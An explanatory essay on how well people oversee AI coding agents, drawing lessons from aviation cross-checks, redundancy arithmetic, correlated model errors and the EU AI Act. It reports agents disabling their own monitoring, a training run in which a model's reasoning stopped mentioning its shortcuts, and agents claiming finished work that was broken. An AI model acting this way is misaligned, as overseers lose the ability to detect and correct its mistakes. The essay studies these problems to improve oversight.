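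Users nearly always approved Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful user would also accept 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. Users evidently did not accept everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, although rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a different one.

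There is better evidence that people find permission requests tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About half of the active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of those rules allowed almost any command.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI model reviews risky actions instead of the user, who decides only in some cases, such as after three blocked actions in a row. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Many users therefore no longer work the way the February figures describe.

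OpenAI has published figures on how its own staff use its coding agent, Codex. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Over a ten-hour working day, that would mean an average of more than six agents running at once. Ordinary users run fewer, though more than a tenth of Codex users run three or more at once at some point each week. One person cannot read six agents' logs at the same time, but running time does not show how much attention the agents received.

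In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about their habits with agents from several companies. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% did so, and for using the internet or connected tools, 36% did. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

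Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more than other developers did. These results are self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspect.

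A click on "approve" is poor evidence that someone read the command, just as a cockpit call-out is poor evidence that a pilot checked the display. In the study by Björklund and colleagues, pilots usually called out a mode change before looking at the label that would have confirmed it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If so, software that uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future may allow commands it should block.

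The study of agents' file handling collected 290 reports of damaged files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (a few reports involved both). Nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without damage, so these reports don't show how often damage occurs.

### Catching one dangerous command

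An experiment can measure how many dangerous actions people miss, which approval rates can't show. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The margin of error for that figure is about two percentage points either way.

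Testers who met the command early refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time. Complacency is a better explanation for this drop than the vigilance decrement, because a permission request stays on the screen until somebody answers it, and testers had learned from dozens of harmless requests that reading them was pointless. People who got through that many requests may also have been quicker to click in the first place.

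The most similar cockpit result comes from the 747-400 study, in which pilots looked at a false mode label but almost never questioned it. In both studies, people had the evidence in front of them and had almost never seen it be wrong. The pilots also had to fly the aircraft, while the testers had to respond to every request but could take as long as they liked. The extra time evidently did not help the testers, who saw no reason to use it.

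The testers worked in a practice environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so a programmer protecting a live database might do much better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with its own product. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests make people careless but asks for independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, especially about attacks hidden in text that the agent reads. An independent repeat of the tester experiment, on people's own projects, would also be valuable.

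### Finding mistakes in code that looks right

Anyone can spot a dangerous command by reading it, but an overseer may find a mistake in finished work only by thinking of the right test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them but broke a written requirement in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

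They found and fixed 28 of 71 such silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied by defect, from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a different set of tasks could have given a very different average.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but many of their own checks could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. In another five, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen, and in the remaining four, the participant recognised the defect but did not fix it.

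Participants had little idea that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it does not prove that slower checking finds more defects.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not measurably affect the fix rate. The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. This fits the laboratory evidence that feedback helps, but practice with the tasks may also have contributed.

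A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly found that people monitored software better when its reliability varied. However, the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

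The airline crews that Berman observed caught most wrong settings on the autopilot panel but almost never caught omitted verifications. A silent defect such as a missing refund is more like an omitted verification, because there is nothing odd to see. Pilots can at least find a missing step by checking a written procedure, while the programmer has to work out from the requirements what should be there.

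### Whether summaries and plans help

Agent developers often try to make review easier by summarising the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using the full log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, occurring six times, was that the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

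The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each kind of summary, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

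The researchers then added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and compared this version with the plain log in a balanced experiment, in which half of the answers were wrong. The table gives the results, with the first row calculated from the published averages.

| Result | Plain log | Log with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
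| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved about 40 seconds when people found an error, but it did not help them find more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the plain log. With 12 participants, the study could not have detected a modest improvement. However, when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the answer was right, which is a bad sign.

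The display may explain some of this, because it put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even if the log was wrong. A captain in the 737 study made a similar mistake when he came back to an open checklist and assumed that the first officer had finished the earlier steps. A summary of the agent's account can save the overseer time, but the overseer needs the aquarium's own price list to check whether the account is true.

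When an agent shows its plan in advance, the overseer can correct it before the agent acts, for example by telling it to use a copy of the database instead of changing the live one. But reading the plan can't catch an error that arises later, such as the guessed ticket price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues, in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The pilot who discovered that Lisbon airport was closed did so while explaining his own plan to the captain. An overseer who only reads an agent's plan doesn't have to do that reasoning, but one who had to explain the plan to a colleague would.

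The checking tasks in all these experiments are artificial, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in much of the field. Participants in the browser study had to judge each answer, and half of the answers were wrong. In ordinary work nobody asks people to judge each answer, and errors may be rarer, so people would probably catch fewer. But they may check more carefully when they care about the work.

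### How far the pilot's job resembles the overseer's

| Condition | Pilot | Overseer of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of failure | Serious faults may be years apart | Ordinary mistakes are common, dangerous actions rare |
| Time pressure | The aircraft cannot stop, and some errors take effect within minutes | The agent can usually wait, though the overseer may have deadlines |
| Reversibility | A crew can correct a setting but not undo a collision | Most actions can be undone, some cannot |
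| Training | Licence, simulator sessions and regular checks | No required training, and skill varies widely |
| Normal behaviour | Assigned altitude, filed route, written procedures | Often vague, and may change during the task |

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often reported finishing when parts were missing or broken. Such frequent mistakes should make people less complacent about the code. Agents delete the wrong database much less often, and an overseer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands is in much the same position as a pilot with a reliable autopilot.

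The largest difference from flying is that people who supervise AI agents can stop the work. A programmer who needs time to think can leave an agent's permission request open overnight, but a lone pilot has to keep flying. The programmer can also replay the log, run the program on test data and restore an earlier version of a file. So findings about pilots who had to act in the first minutes of an emergency mostly do not apply to someone whose agent is editing a copy of a program.

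Few overseers use all of these advantages. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited what their agents did, and 38% relied on automated tests when reviewing code. Checking takes up some of the time that people use agents to save. In the survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a reduced workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

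Anthropic estimated, using its own AI model to classify actions, that 0.8% of the actions customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 120 actions an hour would take about one irreversible action an hour. Some mistakes look harmless when the agent makes them. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent deleted shared copies of code because it had misinterpreted an instruction. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be reversed, which would let people save their attention for the few that can't.

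The pilot's clearest advantage is knowing what the correct value should be. If the controller said 35,000 feet, 36,000 is wrong. Someone overseeing an AI agent can't cross-check its answer without first deciding what a right answer would be. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied from day to day, and participants disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Some people in the same study changed their goal after seeing the first results.

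Overseers also follow no common procedure. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while the kind of work explained 2%. Airlines train every crew to make the same checks, so we can learn something about other pilots from a study of 16, but an average across overseers may describe few of them.

### What EU law asks of overseers

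Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes certain systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring. An agent that screens job applicants could fall into this category, while one that fixes a billing program normally would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state. The article also requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias.

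Awareness of incidents with agents may not help much, since developers who knew of them were no more careful in approving actions. Requiring agents to halt in a safe state would help more, because it lets overseers pause, which a lone pilot cannot do.

The article also bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, which may exempt many of the cases in which a false match would do the most harm.

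A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people checking. This is similar to a cockpit, where the pilot flying does half of the cross-check. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. If they may, the second check could easily become a formality.

None of this applies yet. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

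The article sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee and no minimum share of errors that the person must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says compliance tests could range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A system with a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias could do well on a checklist even if its overseers approved six out of seven dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

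## Where aviation's redundancy assumptions fail for AI agents

The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches relies on redundancy, meaning a second part or person that can do the same job. Airliners carry two pilots, at least two engines and several sets of instruments for the same reason. But a second safeguard adds much protection only if it tends to fail at different times from the first. Aircraft designers work hard to ensure this for machines, but it is less certain for two pilots, or for an AI agent and the person or AI model checking it.

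### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100 and the second catches 90 of those, so 10 errors, or 1%, get past both.

Now suppose that 30% of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a faulty gauge that both of them read. That cause hides 30 of the 1,000 errors from both checkers. Each also misses another 7% for separate reasons, and both miss about 7% of 7%, or five errors. Together they miss 35 errors, or 3.5%:

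0.3 × 0.1 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards. The table shows the effect on two or three checkers who each miss 10% of errors, if the cause affects all of them.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Errors that two checkers miss | Errors that three checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
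| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If each person checking misses 10% of errors independently, a third person catches nine-tenths of the errors the first two miss. If 30% of each person's misses have a common cause, the third catches only about an eighth of them. Halving that share would help more than adding a third person, because two people would then miss 2.2% of errors, compared with 3.0% for three people without the change.

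### Failure rates in aircraft certification

Aircraft certification requires failures to be rarer the more harm they would do. *AC 25.1309-1A*, the FAA's 1988 guidance, calls this "a logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between probability and severity. The table pairs the severity classes Roelen adopted for the eMCO project with the probability limits regulators commonly apply.

| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable rate |
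|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

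According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from an overall target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each failure is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion hours. The 100 is an assumed round number, so the limit is less precise than it looks.

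Few single parts are reliable enough to meet the catastrophic limit, so designers combine them. Two airspeed sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, if they fail independently. But if 1% of the failures have a common cause, such as ice, both will fail about once in 10 million hours. That is a hundred times too often if losing both would be catastrophic. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guide, therefore asks for other safeguards as well, including limiting the damage from each failure, warning the crew and giving them a procedure to follow.

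This calculation does not fully account for pilots. Under the FAA's proposed rule *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a crew error may cause a failure but does not count as one. The rule also excludes sabotage from the outside events designers must consider. Manufacturers analyse crew errors separately, under another rule. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a guide from a manufacturers' association, covers errors a qualified crew might make in the flight deck.

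There are good reasons to assess pilots and equipment separately. A sensor's failure rate is fairly steady, while the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed far more altitude calls when they were busy. Pilots also notice problems that no designer listed, which a failure rate doesn't measure. But this separation means nobody has a figure for the second pilot's contribution, so Rutten and colleagues had to rely on judgement when they found no full substitute for cross-checking.

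### Whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals

A person and an automated aid that watch the same instruments are also a pair of safeguards. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment showing that their failures can be dependent. Eighty students each dealt with 100 events in a simulated flight, and half of the students had an aid that announced events but missed six. Students without the aid overlooked an average of 0.18 of those six events, while students with it overlooked 2.44, about 14 times as many.

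The aid was still useful, because it raised correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100. But its users watched least carefully for the events it missed, so multiplying the aid's miss rate by an unaided person's would have greatly underestimated how often both failed.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person solves this problem. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other did arithmetic problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again missed six events and also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted gauges the students knew to be accurate.

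On average, participants overlooked 1.85 of the six missed events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If partners had checked independently and the overall average were the same, we would expect pairs to overlook about 1.1 events and individuals about 2.6. A study of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large.

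Skitka suggests that one possible reason is social loafing, where people often try less hard when others share the task. In an earlier experiment she cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. The arithmetic may also have kept the second student too busy to help much.

Airline pilots train to work as a crew, so they may do better than students. A companion study at NASA found automation bias in two-pilot crews too, but it had no lone pilots for comparison. The result also concerns only one kind of failure. A second pilot may protect poorly against a computer that misleads both pilots, but protects well when one pilot collapses, because the other is usually well and can take over.

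### Helios 522 and Germanwings 9525

On 14 August 2005, Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737, took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with 121 people on board. Engineers had left the cabin pressure switch on manual after a maintenance check, and the pilots missed this in their checks before and after take-off. As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned of low cabin pressure. On the ground, the same horn warns of a wrong take-off setting, and the crew apparently thought they were hearing that warning. They were still discussing the problem by radio with a company engineer when lack of oxygen disabled both pilots. The autopilot flew on to Athens, where the aircraft circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone on board.

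Both pilots overlooked the same switch, heard the same ambiguous horn and breathed the same thin air. Lack of oxygen also impairs the judgement a pilot needs to recognise it. A third pilot in that cockpit would probably have passed out too. A flight attendant stayed conscious, probably because he had portable oxygen that was independent of the pilots' air supply, but he reached the controls too late, shortly before the first engine stopped.

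Germanwings Flight 9525 shows a different weakness. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. All 150 people on board died.

A pilot who means harm can wait until the other pilot leaves the cockpit, whereas a heart attack is no more likely at that moment. Multiplying the chance of deliberate harm by the share of time the other pilot is away therefore makes no sense. To reduce this risk, European regulators recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, though they later let airlines decide after assessing the risk. An eMCO rest period would also leave one pilot alone, and Rutten and colleagues list mental health problems among the main challenges.

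### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

An overseer who has a second AI model check an agent's work is relying on the two models to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

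Even a checker that is wrong can alert the overseer if its mistake differs from the agent's, because the two will still disagree. If it makes the same mistake, it confirms the agent's error. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if the models came from different companies. This may be partly an artefact of faulty answer keys, because two good models that both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key will be counted as agreeing on a wrong answer. Some wrong answers are also more common than others, among people as well as models.

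Adding more models to a vote doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. An overseer might do better to look up the law when the models disagree, though 15 models will disagree often.

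*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is approximate. Averaging three equally good forecasters removes 53% of the squared error if their errors correlate at 0.2, but only 15% at 0.77.

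All three studies measured answers to questions, not how often a second model catches an agent's mistake. A reviewing model can run the program or consult a source, which may expose a mistake it would have made itself. The results are a good reason not to assume that the models' mistakes are independent, but they do not give the share of common causes to put in the formula.

A human checker probably makes different mistakes than a model does, at least when working from different information. But people who rely on a machine tend to miss problems the machine doesn't detect, as Skitka's students did. They also catch far fewer of an agent's mistakes than the 90% in the example above.

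### Teams of agents

Agents can also leave checks to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent wrote the whole program, while in a team, one agent managed the work and divided the coding among the other eight.

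The instructions set two conflicting goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. With 28 cases among 100 patients, the first goal means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 cost $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The share of cases caught therefore shows which goal the agents favoured.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, programs written by teams of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by single agents. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, were less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Many kept to their assigned part, although the same model working alone would have dealt with the problem.

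The table compares other arrangements with the plain team across all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain disappears when the analysis controls for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
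| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 | 62% |

One coder, the safety lead, was responsible for the whole system and was allowed to change any file. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible. Skitka likewise told both members of each pair to monitor, while an airline crew assigns that job to one pilot.

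The coders wrote different parts, so only the reviewers provided redundancy. All five models came from Anthropic, and another AI model judged from the logs which agents had tested or fixed anything. Runs with more testing had better results, but that does not prove the testing caused them. On a second task, recommending news articles, testing and fixing were less strongly linked to safety.

It is also unclear whether a safety lead would help people as much as it helped agents. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant difference when they varied how accountable they made airline pilots for their performance. Only the pilots who personally felt accountable checked more.

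### Failure rates that change with the task

Engineers can use a valve's past failure rate because the next valve will be nearly identical and do the same job. An AI agent may get a new model every few months and a new kind of task every day. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task (59 points) and the smallest on the news task (3 points). Sonnet 4.6, an older, less capable model, had a gap of about 1 point on sepsis and at least 12 on news. The scores for the two tasks measure different things, but a company that tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer in a team.

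Agents are at least easy to test in bulk. If an agent takes 30,000 actions without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes on such tasks is below about 1 in 10,000 actions. At 120 actions an hour, this takes one agent 250 hours, but 100 copies could do it in two and a half hours. No aircraft manufacturer can test that fast. However, the result applies only to that version of the agent on similar tasks, and someone has to confirm that none of the 30,000 actions involved a serious mistake.

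### Stopping safely and in time

Aviation's procedures assume that an aircraft can stay safe while help is on the way. During an eMCO rest period, the autopilot would keep the aircraft level while the sleeping pilot woke up, but the aircraft would keep burning fuel. Most AI agents can stop, so this assumption often holds better for them than for aircraft.

Aviation's redundancy assumptions fail for tasks that do harm when half done, such as moving customer records from one database to another. Database software can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. But an agent may also have sent emails or paid invoices, and undoing the database changes would not reverse those.

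Overseers could copy the eMCO practice of checking the aircraft's condition before a rest period begins. Before leaving an agent alone, they could confirm that a recent backup exists and that the agent has a safe stopping point.

The time available to intervene depends largely on when the overseer looks. If an agent takes 120 actions an hour, an overseer who looks ten minutes after a mistake will find about 20 later actions, some of which may build on it. Correcting the mistake may not repair those later actions. An agent can wait for the overseer, but this helps only if it waits before taking the consequential step.

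### Instruments that the agent can influence

Pilots sometimes get false readings, but an altimeter's errors do not depend on what the pilot would like to see. Airliners also carry several altimeters, so pilots can compare them. Someone overseeing an AI agent often has to rely on text the agent produced, including its summaries and its written reasoning (the notes a model generates while working towards an answer).

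In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and a longer safety report. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's description of a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

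If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model's reasoning would have included 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Anyone counting these mentions would have seen a slight improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

This run was not used to train any production model, and even at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning. In a comparable run without the pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant. Written reasoning can therefore be useful as long as developers do not train models to make it look good, but an overseer usually cannot check whether they have. A log of commands recorded by separate software is a better record of what the agent did, though it does not show why.

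Aviation also assumes that a monitored system does not interfere with its monitor. An engine, for example, does not adjust its own temperature sensor. But AI agents have weakened their own safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent goes seriously wrong in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses 10% of those cases. If the agent's and monitor's failures are independent, 1 task in 1,000 goes seriously wrong unnoticed. If the agent also disables the monitoring in a fifth of the bad cases, the figure rises to 2.8 in 1,000. As on the Germanwings flight, the check is then more likely to be missing when something is wrong. The agent could disable the monitoring without intending harm, since it may just treat it as an obstacle to its task.

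### Training and incident reports

In its guide to crew errors, GAMA assumes that the crew is qualified, but most overseers of AI agents need no qualification. Skitka's experiment on pairs also tested which kinds of training help. Students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Students who were told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer than after ordinary training. An on-screen prompt to verify had no effect.

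None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not announce them. The AI Act's requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias might therefore help them question a bad suggestion, but it is less likely to help when an agent fails to report a problem. A licence would have to test whether overseers look for missing information, as well as whether they know about the bias.

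Pilots also learn from incidents at other airlines. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive database for flight crews and air traffic controllers. Pilots can use it to report serious mistakes they nearly made. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can show that a type of error happens but not how often.

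Overseers of AI agents depend more on what companies choose to publish and what users complain about in public. Public databases of AI incidents draw largely on news stories, which rarely cover mistakes that someone caught in time. Two companies could therefore discover the same weakness separately, even if their agents use the same model.

Agents have one advantage here, because software can record everything they do. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that were never there. So an incident report with a complete log could be more accurate than a pilot's account, if companies were willing to share the log.

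### What can restore some independence

Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes, but the measured benefit varies. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic design about 8 points more often. In the set of 71 models, the same-company difference was only 2 points. A second model from another company is therefore a somewhat better checker on average, but its mistakes are still far from independent of the first model's.

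There is better evidence for making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. In most of Srinivasan and colleagues' programming tests, teams that did this and had a written safety specification came close to the results of single agents. Putting one agent in charge of safety makes it more likely that some agent runs the check at all, but it does not make the agents' mistakes more independent, and a team whose lead misunderstands the goal could still fail.

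Automatic tests can provide a more independent check because they run the program and compare its output with a known answer. A persuasive explanation from the agent can't change the result. But if the agent writes both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. In the billing example, an agent that forgets about refunds probably won't write a test for them. A person can prevent this by writing the tests from the requirements before the agent starts, although errors in the requirements can still make both the program and the tests wrong.

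Restricted permissions do not depend on anyone noticing a mistake. An agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, even if every checker fails. In certification terms, the restriction makes the agent's failures less severe, so a higher failure rate becomes acceptable. It also keeps the agent from accessing its own monitoring, if someone outside the agent's reach controls the permissions. However, the agent can do less, and users may loosen restrictions that get in their way.

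Making actions reversible also reduces the severity of mistakes, because the overseer has time to discover and undo them. A backup helps only if the agent cannot delete or overwrite it along with the original. Restoring files does not help if the agent has already sent their contents to someone else.

Staged approval limits how much an agent's work can affect at first. A company might apply a new billing program to 1% of its customers, compare the bills with those from the old program, and only then extend it to everyone. The comparison provides information that nobody had when approving the code. If the same person instead approves three stages from the same summary, a mistake in the summary can get through all three.

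None of the experiments described here measured how much harm automatic tests, restricted permissions, reversible actions or staged approval prevent when people oversee AI agents. The case for these protections rests on engineering logic, which is strong for restricted permissions and weaker for staged approval, because approval still depends on a person reading carefully. A useful experiment would give several groups of overseers the same faulty agent but different protections, and compare the damage as well as the number of errors caught.
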